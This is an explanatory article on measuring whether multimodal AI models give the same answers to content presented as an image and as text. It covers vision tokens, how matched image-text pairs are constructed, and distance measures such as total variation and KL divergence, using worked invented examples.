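# Cross-Modal Consistency: Measuring Whether a Multimodal Model Answers the Same from an Image as from Text

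## What a multimodal model outputs when it reads an image or a text

A multimodal model is a machine-learning system that accepts more than one kind of input. The kind at issue accepts images and text, and answers in text. Much content can reach such a model in either form: a user can type out an exam question or photograph it, paste a contract or upload the scan. Cross-modal consistency is the degree to which the model's answers stay the same when only the form of the input, its modality, changes. Often they do not stay the same. To see how that can happen, it helps to follow one question through a model twice:

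*Which of these metals melts at the lowest temperature? A. lead, B. tin, C. zinc, D. aluminium. Reply with one letter.* (The right answer is B.)

### The question as text

A tokenizer cuts the typed question into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Every token comes from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). The metals question is roughly thirty tokens long. The model replaces each token with an embedding, a list of *d* numbers learned in training, and passes the sequence to its language backbone. The backbone is a transformer, a stack of layers in which each position can take in information from earlier positions.

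What comes out at the last position is a single vector *h*, again *d* numbers long. The model stores one further learned vector for every token in the vocabulary and multiplies it with *h* to get that token's score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token) = exp(score of the token) / sum of exp(score) over the whole vocabulary

At each step, the model outputs a probability for each token that might come next. A separate procedure, the decoder, picks one token and appends it to the sequence, and the model runs again to predict the next one.

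### The same question as a picture

When someone sends the question only as a rendered image, meaning a picture of its text, a second network called the vision encoder processes it instead of the tokenizer. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the sizes for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. The encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64 by 64 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and computes a vector for each of the 4,096 patches. Averaging the vectors of neighbouring patches reduces the grid to 16 by 16. A linear projection then converts the remaining 256 vectors to the backbone's input width *d*, which produces the vision tokens.

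The term "vision token" is a little misleading, because a vision token is a vector with arbitrary values rather than an entry in a vocabulary. In Gemma 3, each one corresponds to a square of 56 by 56 pixels, whose edges can cut through words. In Qwen2.5-VL, according to *A Failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026), the image vectors join the text embeddings in one sequence, and the language model treats both alike. Whether the input is an image or text, the same layers produce a last vector *h*, and the same softmax produces a distribution over the same vocabulary.

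Designs vary in the details. Qwen3-VL, an open model family from Alibaba, uses a small two-layer network to merge each two-by-two block of image features into one vision token. It also adds features from three depths of the vision encoder directly to the first three layers of the backbone, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Its successor, Qwen3.5, trained on mixed text, images and video from the start, but it still has an encoder that makes vision tokens and inserts them into the stream of language tokens, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026). Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *Reading, Not Thinking* that all six open models they tested follow this plan.

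The model's design does not guarantee that an image and a text produce the same *h*. Thirty vectors from a lookup table and 256 vectors from a vision encoder are very different inputs, so any agreement between their results has to come from training. The developers of Qwen3-VL first trained only the merging network, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images, visual knowledge and text-recognition data, and kept the encoder and the backbone fixed. They then trained all the parts together.

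### From the next token to the answer

The model's next-token distribution covers its whole vocabulary, but only four entries matter for scoring a multiple-choice question with options A to D. The simplest way to get a distribution over the options is to take the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of the reply and rescale them to sum to one.

Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, describe two ways this shortcut fails. The model may be about to write a full sentence, so nearly all the probability goes to words like "I" or "The", and the little left for the four letters is meaningless. Or the reply may begin with "A" as an article, as in "A possible answer could be C", which can be mistaken for option A. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, Gemma-2-9B scored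 33.9% by first-token probabilities and 72.1% when the researchers started its reply with a phrase that leads straight into the letter, though the model itself was unchanged. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, had already found that the option with the highest first-token probability often differs from the option the model then names, even when the prompt prescribes the answer format.

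Many current models also reason in writing before they choose a letter, so their first token reveals very little about their answer. For these models, the distribution over whole responses matters instead. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on everything before it (*Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) gives the formula). The probability that the model answers B is the sum of the probabilities of all responses that choose B. Nobody can compute that sum directly. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of only twenty tokens. One can instead estimate the probability by having the model answer many times and counting how often it chooses B.

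A model's *predictive distribution* is the set of probabilities it assigns to its possible answers for a given input. For a multiple-choice question, those answers are the options. The definition also applies when the model reasons before answering, but the distribution is then much harder to observe.

Whether a model gives the "same output" for an image as for text depends on which of these distributions is compared. *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?* (Ge, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about long articles, given either as text or as rendered images. On the questions that Qwen3.8-27B got right in both forms, its output was typically 2.5 times as long when the article came as an image. Comparing only the chosen options would miss this difference, which affects the cost for anyone who pays by the output token.

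### Temperature, and what one printed answer hides

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the decoder favors the more probable tokens. In the form that *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) uses, the decoder raises each probability to the power 1/*t* and rescales the results to add up to one. At *t* = 1, the probabilities stay the same. Higher values flatten the distribution and lower values sharpen it. At *t* = 0, the decoder always picks the most probable token.

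An invented example shows how this affects a comparison between modalities. Suppose the model answers the metals question with a single letter, and that at temperature 1 the probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.15, 0.70, 0.10 and 0.05 from the text, and 0.40, 0.45, 0.10 and 0.05 from the picture. Lead (A) is much less likely than tin (B) from the text, but almost as likely from the picture.

| Temperature | Chance of "B" from the text | Chance of "B" from the picture |
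|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

At temperature 0 the model prints B both times and looks perfectly consistent. At 0.5 the two forms differ more than they do at 1. The size of the difference therefore depends on the decoder's setting as well as on the model, and a measurement that leaves out the temperature is incomplete. (Where the model reasons first, temperature acts on every token of the reasoning, and its effect on the final letter no longer follows this simple rule.)

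Comparing printed answers can also exaggerate a difference. Suppose a model gives B a probability of 0.51 and A a probability of 0.49 when it reads the text, and the reverse when it reads the image. At temperature 0, it prints B for the text and A for the image, even though the two distributions are almost the same.

Studies use different temperatures. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) ran their models at temperature 0 so that others could reproduce the results, which meant they recorded the most probable continuation for each input. Ge ran Qwen at temperature 1 and took three answers per question, which gives a rough view of how much the answers vary. Even at temperature 0, a commercial service's outputs are not fully repeatable, because the way the provider batches requests can shift the probabilities slightly.

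A model's answers to one image and its text equivalent may differ by chance, or match despite a real difference in how the model responds to the two inputs. One of the thirteen researchers interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) complained of a similar problem in comparing two models, that "a single output from model A could have also come from model B".

### Three things called a "modality gap"

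The *cross-modal gap* measures how much a model's predictive distribution changes when the content and the question stay fixed and only the form in which they reach the model changes. It is the total variation distance between the two distributions, averaged over a stated population of contents, questions and renderings. The total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. In the invented example at temperature 1, the distance for the one question is 0.25, which is the drop in the probability of B.

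The definition allows for a model to do better from either the image or the text. Singh and colleagues asked models to count rectangles and trapeziums, given either a drawing or the code that produces it. Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral did far better from the drawing.

The phrase "modality gap" is more common in the literature, and it has more than one meaning. Sun and colleagues introduce it for predictions that are "different, and frequently worse" when text is given as an image, but then measure it as a difference in accuracy. The *accuracy gap* is accuracy with text input minus accuracy with image input. It can be close to zero even when many of the answers differ. Van Sprang and colleagues gave Mistral-Small simple systems of equations as text, as an image and as a mixture of both. It solved 60.7%, 62.0% and 62.0% of them, respectively, but gave the same answer in all three forms on only 41.3%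 of the questions, even though it had transcribed every image correctly. If accuracy does differ between text and image, the share of answers that changed must be at least as large as the difference.

The third meaning concerns the inside of the model, and Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, established it. They studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that writes no answers at all. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and its training pulls the vector of each picture towards the vector of its caption. One would expect pictures and captions to end up intermingled. The researchers took 5,000 captioned photographs and found two separate clouds. Their measure of the separation is

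Δ = (mean of the image embeddings) − (mean of the text embeddings)

and the length of Δ is the *embedding gap*. In CLIP, where every embedding has length 1, it came to 0.82.

The gap arises partly because an untrained network's outputs already lie in a narrow cone, and two networks with different random weights have different cones. The training objective then keeps the cones apart. When Liang and colleagues trained a CLIP model whose image and text clouds started only 0.04 apart, the distance grew to 0.75. They did not argue for closing the gap. Results were slightly better with a wider gap on some image-classification tasks and with a narrower one on others, and a wider gap gave better results on a fairness test using photographs of faces.

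Two embeddings can be far apart and still give the same answer. In Qwen3.5-9B the vector *h* has 4,096 components, but the relative probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D depend only on the differences between their four scores, which puts three linear conditions on *h*. Two vectors can therefore lie far apart along any of at least 4,093 independent directions and still give exactly the same relative probabilities. A small step along one of the few other directions can change the answer from tin to lead. Only experiments can show whether separated embeddings and differing answers tend to occur together in trained models, and van Sprang and colleagues report a correlation.

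### Where both forms occur

Models routinely receive text as images. Software agents that operate a computer work from screenshots, and offices keep records as scans and PDFs. Developers train models for this. The training data for Qwen3-VL included about 30 million text-recognition samples, three million PDFs from the public web and another four million internal documents. Users often don't expect the format to affect the reply, for example when one applicant pastes a letter into a form and another uploads a photograph of the same letter.

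A newer reason is that an image can use fewer tokens than the text it shows. A picture in Gemma 3 takes up 256 tokens however much text it contains, which is more than the metals question needs as text but fewer than a dense page does. Wei, Sun and Li (2025), in *DeepSeek-OCR*, built a model around this idea and recovered the text with 97% precision while using up to ten times fewer vision tokens than text tokens. At twenty times fewer, accuracy fell to about 60%. The model may have guessed some of the text from context. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, found that its accuracy dropped from about 90% to 20% when they scrambled words and sentences so that context no longer helped. In early tests with general-purpose models, Li, Lan and Zhou (2025), in *Text or Pixels?*, saved nearly half the tokens on a retrieval task and a summarisation task without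 a loss in performance.

In Ge's tests on newer reasoning models, with rendering chosen to protect accuracy, images cut the input by a factor of only 1.1 to 2, and longer reasoning offset part of that saving. With output priced at five times input, Qwen and GLM, another open model, cost more with images than with text. Kimi-K3 cost about 15% less with images on the article questions, but its accuracy fell from 95.1% to 92.0%, so at least about 3% of its answers changed.

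## Making an image and a text carry the same content

Measuring the cross-modal gap starts with *matched pairs*, each an image and a text meant to carry the same information for the question asked. If one contains a fact that the other lacks, a model may have good reason to give different answers, and the measured gap will reflect faults in the pairs as well as the model's behaviour.

### When two inputs count as the same

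Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Consistency in Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave a formal definition. They describe a task as a piece of data *d* together with a query *q*. A converter K turns data in modality *a* into data in modality *b*, as a screenshot tool does when it turns text into an image. The converter preserves information for *q* if it keeps everything needed to answer *q*, so that the original and the converted version have the same correct answer. A model M is consistent between the two modalities if such a conversion never changes its output:

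M(*d*, *q*) = M(K(*d*), *q*) for all data *d* in modality *a* and all queries *q*

Whether a conversion between image and text preserves enough information depends on the question. Suppose a photograph shows four labelled bars of metal and a text lists the four names. The text is enough to work out which metal melts at the lowest temperature, but not which bar is longest.

Having the same correct answer is a weak requirement on its own. The sentence "The answer is B" has the same correct answer as a picture of the metals question, yet it tells the model far more. When the comparison covers whole predictive distributions, the two inputs have to support every possible answer equally well:

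P(answer | image, question) = P(answer | text, question)

Here P is the probability that an ideal predictor would assign, meaning one that draws exactly the conclusions the input justifies.

Zhang and colleagues assume that a suitable converter exists for every query and leave finding it to others. For their experiments, they chose tasks where one clearly exists. They note that one may not exist for detecting emotion in speech, because a transcript loses the tone of voice.

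*Lost in Translation* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper with the same first author, sorted tasks along these lines, borrowing from research on bilingual speakers. If *f* turns an image *x* into a description and *g* is the model, a task is *translation-invariant* when we would expect *g*(*x*) = *g*(*f*(*x*)), because the description keeps what the task needs. Equations, word problems and factual questions are translation-invariant. In a *translation-variant* task, such as counting the objects in a photograph or solving a maze, the conversion loses core information. Only the invariant tasks can measure inconsistency, since even a perfect system should answer differently once that information is gone.

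This split is flawed because it treats the loss as a property of the task, when the loss also depends on the description. For example, a maze that can't be solved from a one-sentence caption can be solved from a list of all its walls. The 2024 definition avoids this problem by stating the requirement relative to a converter and a query.

Even in an invariant task, the text version can add information that the image lacks. One task, used in both papers, shows coloured circles joined by arrows and asks which colour comes up after a given number of steps. The text version lists the arrows as rules, which gives them an order they don't have in the drawing. The last rule in the list could reveal the answer, so the researchers shuffled the rules.

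### Rendering text, and the REST recipe

Researchers build pairs in five main ways, and each of them changes something besides the modality.

| Construction | Kept | Lost | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendering a text | The visible characters, in order | Invisible characters, such as tabs | Font, size, line breaks |
| Using a document page | The wording | Little, if the page is legible | Layout, figures, neighbouring text |
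| Transcribing an image | The words | Layout, often indentation | Transcription errors |
| Captioning a photograph | Whatever the writer mentions | Everything else | The writer's errors and interpretations |
| Replacing a word by a picture | The rest of the sentence | The generality of the word | The details of one example |

Rendering comes closest to full equivalence. The REST benchmark, which van Sprang and colleagues built for their comparison of text, image and mixed inputs, follows a recipe that others can copy:

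1. Take questions from existing sets: MMLU, the science exam ARC, and GSM-Symbolic, a collection of school maths problems. Drop every question longer than 800 characters, a limit that came from trial runs. Also drop every question with LaTeX, the code for typesetting formulas, because it is unclear what counts as a correct transcription of a formula.
2. Draw the text in black DejaVu Sans on a white background at 200 dots per inch (DPI).
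3. Prepare three forms of each question. In the text form, everything is typed. In the image form, the picture contains the whole question with any answer options, and only the instruction is typed. In the mixed form of a multiple-choice question, the picture contains the question and the options are typed. For an open question, the picture contains the background and the final question is typed.
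4. In a separate request, tell the model to copy the text in the image exactly and not to solve anything.
5. For each model, keep the questions whose letters and digits it copied without a single error.
6. Have the model answer all three forms, reasoning step by step, and compare the answers.

The researchers added 150 new puzzles that no model could have seen in training. Each uses three to five letters that stand for whole numbers from 1 to 9. The model gets clues such as 2A + B = 15 and has to find the value of a final expression. The puzzles are easy to read because they use very few symbols.

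The mixed form could have favoured one arrangement over the other, so van Sprang and colleagues also swapped the typed and drawn parts. The results shifted by 1 to 5%, and neither arrangement was easier across models. However, their prompts differ slightly between forms. The multiple-choice prompts end with a sample answer to show the required format, and this answer is A in the text form, C in the image form and B in the mixed form. A weak model might copy the sample, as the smallest DeepSeek model did when it had to transcribe the equation puzzles.

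Where the instruction goes also affects the results. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues drew the whole prompt into the image and told GPT-4V, an early multimodal model from OpenAI, to answer without any reasoning steps, because it might otherwise have turned the image into text while reasoning. Sun and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-32B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It solved 94.9% of them when the instruction was drawn into the image and 4.5% of the same problems when the instruction was typed alongside.

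### What perfect transcription controls for

REST includes a copying test to rule out the possibility that a model's answer changed because it could not read the words. Poor reading explains very little on this benchmark, since leaving out the questions that a model failed to copy raised its average agreement rate by at most 1.6 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues found something similar with GPT-4V, which was about as consistent on the equations it transcribed wrongly as on the others, though they tested only 50 questions per set.

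But a model that copies every word correctly when told to copy may still misread one when told to solve. It may also have filled in some of the words from context, as DeepSeek-OCR seems to do. The scoring is also a little lenient because it ignores mathematical symbols, so "A + B = 15" and "A − B = 15" count as the same text. Van Sprang and colleagues found that counting the symbols did not change the consistency scores.

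A model can also fail the test even though it can read. DeepSeek-OCR transcribed all the equation puzzles perfectly with the prompt that its developers recommend, but produced no fully correct transcriptions with REST's own prompt. The test therefore measures whether a model follows the instruction as well as whether it can read.

Keeping only the questions a model transcribes perfectly also changes which questions are tested. Each model is then scored on its own set, which ranges from 70% of the questions for the smallest DeepSeek model to 99% for GPT-5-mini. This restriction is useful for finding out why answers differ, but someone who uploads a blurred scan cares about the answer, whether an error comes from reading or reasoning. The cross-modal gap as defined here includes reading errors, so a study that removes them should report the gap both with and without them, as van Sprang and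 colleagues do.

### Two notations, document pages and transcripts

*SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that text rendered as an image mainly tests whether a model can recognise symbols, because the picture contains the same notation as the text. Its benchmark instead uses fields in which experts have both a visual notation and a text notation. A chess position appears as a board or as a line of letters and digits in a format called FEN. A molecule appears as a structural diagram or a string of characters, a melody as sheet music or in a letter code, and a network as points joined by lines or as a table of connections. Standard software converts the text into the image, and each of the 3,200 questions is meant to be solvable from either.

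Whether these pairs match can depend on the query. A full FEN string also records whose turn it is and which castling moves remain available, which a plain picture of the board does not show. The two match only if the question supplies that information or does not depend on it. Conversely, a drawing of a network must give each point a position, even though the table gives none. Tang and colleagues concede that absolute equivalence is "a theoretical ideal" and aim to preserve the essential symbols.

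An image and a text that carry the same information can also take different amounts of work to use. Following a path through a drawing is a different task from looking up the same path in a table, so a model's answers may differ because of the work each notation requires. Tang and colleagues want to measure this effect, but it differs from the gap between a model's answers to a typed sentence and to a picture of that sentence.

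Real documents are closer to what people upload. Sun and colleagues used PDF pages from scientific articles and screenshots of Wikipedia pages. To keep the comparison fair, they removed questions about the articles that depended on tables or figures. Other differences between the image and the text are harder to remove. They converted only the relevant pages of each article, which narrows the search for the answer unless the text version is cut in the same way. A Wikipedia page may also have changed since someone copied the passage from it.

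Such details matter because almost all the models did better with the article pages than with the text. GPT-5.2 scored 52% with the text and 77% with the pages. Sun and colleagues attribute the gain to training on many real PDFs, and found that accuracy was lower when they rendered the same material artificially. The lower accuracy fits their explanation, but it would also happen if the original pages contained something useful that the extracted text lacked.

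Transcription goes the other way, from image to text. A small error can change the task. In Zhang and colleagues' 2024 dataset, for example, one equation is 2x + 4 = |−17 + 3|, so x is 5. Without the vertical bars, x would be −9. Zhang and colleagues used text-recognition software and had people check every result.

In one setting, Sun and colleagues had models copy the text from an image and then solve the task from their own copy. Several models scored zero this way on a test of writing Python code, probably because the copies had lost the indentation and line structure, which are part of the meaning in Python. One wrong operator can do more damage than ten wrong articles, and the share of words a model got wrong correlated only weakly with its accuracy on images (0.238).

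### Captions, and pictures in place of words

A photograph has no original text to recover, so someone has to decide what to write down. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, distinguish two ways a caption can depart from its image. They call it selection bias when the caption omits some of the content, and perturbation bias when it alters content that it mentions. In their example, the caption for a picture of a large black cat describes a red cat, which omits the size and alters the colour.

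In their mathematical model, the image always contains all the meaningful features, and only the text can omit some. This is a simplification, because a caption may give someone's name or describe what happened an hour earlier, which a photograph does not show. The mismatch can matter a great deal when researchers compare photographs of people with written descriptions, because a photograph shows a face and clothes that the description may not mention.

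Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CaptionQA*, measured how much image information captions lose. They collected 657 images and, with the help of language models, wrote about 50 multiple-choice questions for each. They discarded questions that a language model could answer without the image. The model under test then wrote a caption, and a text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, answered the questions from the caption alone. Compared with the tested model's own answers from the image, scores fell by 9.2% to 16.4% for strong commercial models and by up to 32.4% for open models. Part of this drop may be due to the change of answering model.

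Their scoring distinguishes captions that omit a fact from captions that get it wrong, and penalizes omissions less. Most questions include the option "Cannot answer from the caption". If Qwen picks it, the caption has probably omitted the fact, while a wrong answer suggests that the caption is misleading. On a question with four ordinary options, a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and "cannot answer" 0.30, slightly more than the average of 0.25 from guessing.

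*Read Before You Use* (2026) covers 245 cases in which a stored image was enough to answer a question. When captions replaced the images, 60.8% of the questions could still be answered fully with captions from GPT-4o-mini, and 67.3% with captions from Qwen3-VL-4B. In one case, the captions mentioned a whiteboard with dates but left out that some were crossed out, a detail needed to answer the question.

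Longer descriptions help, but they don't guarantee that the text carries the same content as the image. In *CAST*, Dagan, Loginova and Batra (2024) used photographs whose human-written descriptions average 136 words. A model listed what two photographs had in common and later judged whether its own statements were true. MiniCPM V2, a small open model, accepted 91% of them when given the photographs again and 50% when given the descriptions instead. Dagan and colleagues consider such a drop partly expected, because a statement may concern something the description doesn't mention.

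A picture that replaces a single word contains more detail than the word. A picture of a dog, for example, has to show a particular breed and colour, which the word "dog" leaves unspecified. In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) accept that such pairs cannot be perfectly equivalent and require instead that the meaning can be recovered from the picture as text.

### When an ideal predictor should answer differently

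The whiteboard makes a useful example with invented details. Suppose the photograph shows four possible dates for a meeting, with all but 17 May crossed out. The question is: *On which date is the meeting? A. 3 May, B. 10 May, C. 17 May, D. 24 May.* One caption lists the four dates and omits the crossings-out. Another alters them and claims that only 10 May is left. If nothing else favours any of the dates, an ideal predictor that takes its input at face value gives these probabilities:

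| Input | A | B | C | D | Total variation distance from the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Caption that omits the crossings-out | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Caption that alters them | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With the first caption, the distance of 0.75 is correct behaviour. A model with a distance of 0 would be wrong about at least one of the inputs. If it gave C a probability of 1 both times, it would be more certain than the caption justifies, and over many captions of this kind it would be right only a quarter of the time. If it gave every date a probability of 0.25 both times, it would be ignoring what the photograph plainly shows.

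With altered content, the right answer depends on how reliable the caption is. Suppose captions name the remaining date correctly nine times out of ten, and the errors are spread evenly over the other three dates. An ideal predictor that knows this gives the stated date a probability of 0.9. The distance between this prediction and the one from the photograph is 0.1 when the caption is right and about 0.97 when it is wrong, and averages 0.19. A model that treated every caption as certain would have a smaller average distance, 0.10, but would be overconfident.

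The baseline for a model's gap is the gap an ideal predictor would show on the same pairs. This baseline is unknown for photographs and captions, but it is zero or very close to it for fully legible rendered text, so any larger gap there comes from the model.

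## Measuring the distance between two answer distributions

Take a matched pair with this question: *Which planet has the hottest surface? A. Mercury, B. Venus, C. Earth, D. Mars.* Venus is right, but Mercury is tempting because it is closest to the Sun. Suppose a model gives the following probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| Option | From the text | From the image | Text minus image | Smaller of the two |
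|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Mercury | 0.70 | 0.45 | +0.25 | 0.45 |
| B. Venus | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| C. Earth | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| D. Mars | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

Mercury is the most probable answer from either input, so at temperature 0 the model outputs A both times. But the model assigns Mercury a much lower probability when given the image. The total variation distance expresses this change as a single number and has three equivalent definitions.

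### Total variation distance

The easiest definition to calculate with is half the sum of the absolute differences. With P for the text distribution and Q for the image distribution:

TV(P, Q) = ½ × sum over all answers of |P(answer) − Q(answer)|

For the planet question this is ½ × (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.05 + 0) = 0.25. The formula halves the sum because each shift of probability appears in it twice. The 0.25 that Mercury loses between text and image is the same 0.25 that Venus and Earth gain. The distance is therefore the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other.

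Gibbs and Su (2002) warn in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics* that some authors leave out the half. Without it, the distance for the planet question would be 0.50, so it is worth checking the formula before comparing published figures.

The distance is also the largest difference in probability for any event, where an event is a set of answers such as "A" or "B or C":

TV(P, Q) = maximum over all events E of |P(E) − Q(E)|

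Four options make 16 possible events. The event "A" has a probability of 0.70 from the text and 0.45 from the image, a difference of 0.25, which no other event exceeds. For "A or B" the difference is only 0.05, because the drop in A's probability and the rise in B's nearly cancel. The event containing every answer that is more probable from the text always reaches the largest difference, since adding any other answer cannot increase it and removing one of these answers reduces it.

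This version guarantees that switching from the text to the image changes the probability of any set of answers by at most 0.25. It also shows how well an observer who sees only the answer could tell which input the model got. Suppose a fair coin decides between the text and the image. The observer's best strategy is to guess "text" after A, "image" after B or C, and either one after D, which is right 62.5% of the time. In general, the best success rate is ½ + TV/2, which rises from 50% at a distance of 0 to 100% at a distance of 1.

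The last definition is less obvious. Imagine drawing one answer from each distribution, with the freedom to link the two draws in any way. The only condition is that the text answer, looked at alone, still follows P and the image answer still follows Q. Mathematicians call such a linked pair of draws a coupling. The total variation distance is the smallest chance of disagreement that any coupling can achieve:

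TV(P, Q) = minimum over all couplings of Pr(text answer ≠ image answer)

Valiant and Wootters (2025), in *Mixing Times, Strong Stationary Times, and Coupling*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, explain how to build the best coupling. For each answer, take the smaller of its two probabilities. In the planet example these add up to 0.75, which is the overlap between the distributions. With probability 0.75, a single draw from the overlap supplies both answers. The rest of the time, the text answer comes from the options that are more probable from the text, and the image answer from those that are more probable from the image. This produces six possible pairs:

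| Text answer | Image answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.45 |
| B | B | 0.20 |
| C | C | 0.05 |
| D | D | 0.05 |
| A | B | 0.20 |
| A | C | 0.05 |

The text answer is A in three rows, whose probabilities add up to 0.70, as they should. The answers differ only in the last two rows, which have a total probability of 0.25. No coupling can make this probability lower, because both answers can be Mercury at most 45% of the time, both can be Venus at most 20% of the time, and so on.

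A model draws its answers to two separate requests independently, so they disagree more often than answers coordinated in this way. For the planet question, they differ about 60% of the time. Levin's *Coupling* gives the general formula for two coins that land heads with probabilities *p* and *q*. Independent tosses differ with probability *p* + *q* − 2*pq*, while the best coupling reduces this to |*p* − *q*|. For a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1.

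If you sample one answer per input and count how often the image and text answers differ, the result includes the model's ordinary randomness, so it can be high even when the modality has no effect. In the planet example, two independent answers to the same image differ 62.5% of the time, slightly more often than a text answer differs from an image answer, even though the distance from the image distribution to itself is 0.

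### KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence

A common alternative is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over all answers of P(answer) × ln[P(answer) / Q(answer)]

It averages, over the answers the model gives to the text, the logarithm of how much more probable each one is from the text than from the image. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. From text to image the planet example gives

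0.70 × ln(0.70/0.45) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.40) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.10) + 0 ≈ 0.136 nats

The KL divergence from image to text is about 0.148 nats. KL therefore depends on which distribution comes first. It also fails the triangle inequality, which total variation satisfies. If the text and mixed forms of a question are 0.10 apart in total variation, and the mixed and image forms are 0.15 apart, then the text and image forms are at most 0.25 apart. A bound found by adding KL divergences in this way may not hold.

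A KL value does limit how large the total variation distance can be. Pinsker's inequality gives the limit:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q) / 2)

With 0.136 nats, the limit is about 0.26, only just above the true value of 0.25. At 2 nats the formula gives 1, which is no help because total variation never exceeds 1. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality for such large divergences:

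TV(P, Q) ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL(P‖Q)))

At 2 nats, this still gives a limit of 0.93. For the planet question, it gives 0.36, so Pinsker's inequality is the better choice there.

Neither inequality works in the other direction, because KL can be enormous even when the total variation distance is tiny. Suppose the model gives Mars a probability of 0.01 from the text and exactly 0 from the image, and the missing 0.01 goes to Earth. The total variation distance is then 0.01, but KL from text to image is infinite because the formula divides by zero. Total variation needs no special condition on zeros, as *Refined Pinsker's and reverse Pinsker's inequalities for probability distributions of different dimensions* (2022) points out.

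Zero probabilities are common in practice, although the softmax formula never produces an exact zero. A decoder at temperature 0 gives every answer except one a probability of 0. Estimating probabilities by counting samples can also produce zeros, as when Mars never comes up in twenty sampled answers.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, or JS, avoids infinite values by comparing both distributions with their midpoint M = (P + Q)/2:

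JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The midpoint gives a positive probability to every answer that is possible from either input, so no term divides by zero. Swapping the two distributions doesn't change the result, which never exceeds ln 2, about 0.693 nats. For the planet question it is about 0.035 nats.

The table compares all three measures. Its last row compares an ideal predictor's answers from the whiteboard photograph with its answers from the caption that omits the crossings-out.

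| | Total variation | KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same in both directions? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Range | 0 to 1 | 0 to infinity | 0 to 0.693 nats |
| Zero probabilities | No difficulty | Can make it infinite | No difficulty |
| What the number means | Largest change in the probability of any event | Average log ratio of probabilities | Average KL to the midpoint |
| Planet question | 0.25 | 0.136 or 0.148 | 0.035 |
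| Whiteboard and caption | 0.75 | 1.39 or infinite | 0.38 |

Roh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *BUZZY*, used Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare a multimodal model's option probabilities with and without the image, while the question and options stayed as typed text. To make the two distributions comparable, they required the model to reply with a single option letter and no reasoning before it. On all five of their benchmarks, the divergence tended to be larger when the model answered correctly.

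A large divergence was a good sign in that experiment because the image contained information the typed text lacked. The same calculation works for a matched pair, where a large divergence is a bad sign.

Gibbs and Su advise choosing a measure partly by whether its interpretation suits the problem. That favours total variation here, since a value of 0.25 can be read directly as a statement about how often answers change. One advantage of KL is that it adds up over independent parts, while total variation has no such simple rule. Ten independent answers to the planet question therefore have a KL of 1.36 nats, ten times that of one answer.

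Total variation can also be small when the change is important. Suppose a model recommends a dangerous dose of a drug with probability 0.0001 when it reads a typed prescription and 0.01 when it reads a scan, while its other answers keep their relative proportions. The distance is only 0.0099, but the dangerous answer is a hundred times as likely from the scan. If a particular rare answer is the concern, it is better to report its probability separately.

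Total variation also ignores how far apart two answers are. If a model always reads an invoice total as 100 from the text and 101 from the image, the distance is 1, and it would still be 1 if the image answer were always 900. For numerical answers, the Wasserstein distance accounts for this gap. Gibbs and Su describe it as the smallest average difference that any coupling can achieve. It is 1 when the image answer is 101 and 800 when it is 900. Multiple-choice letters usually have no natural scale, so treating all changes alike is reasonable for them.

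### How the distance relates to benchmark scores

Most benchmarks record one answer per input instead of a distribution. If a model is deterministic, each distribution puts probability 1 on a single answer. The total variation distance for a question is then 0 if the two answers match and 1 if they differ, and its average over questions is the disagreement rate.

The consistency score that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024 is the share of pairs with matching answers, so for a deterministic model it equals 1 minus the average distance. They reported that GPT-4V scored 0.92 on mathematical reasoning even though it got most problems wrong, with an accuracy of 0.40 from text and 0.36 from images. Their decoding temperature was low but not zero, so some of the mismatches in the other 8% of pairs may come from randomness rather than the modality.

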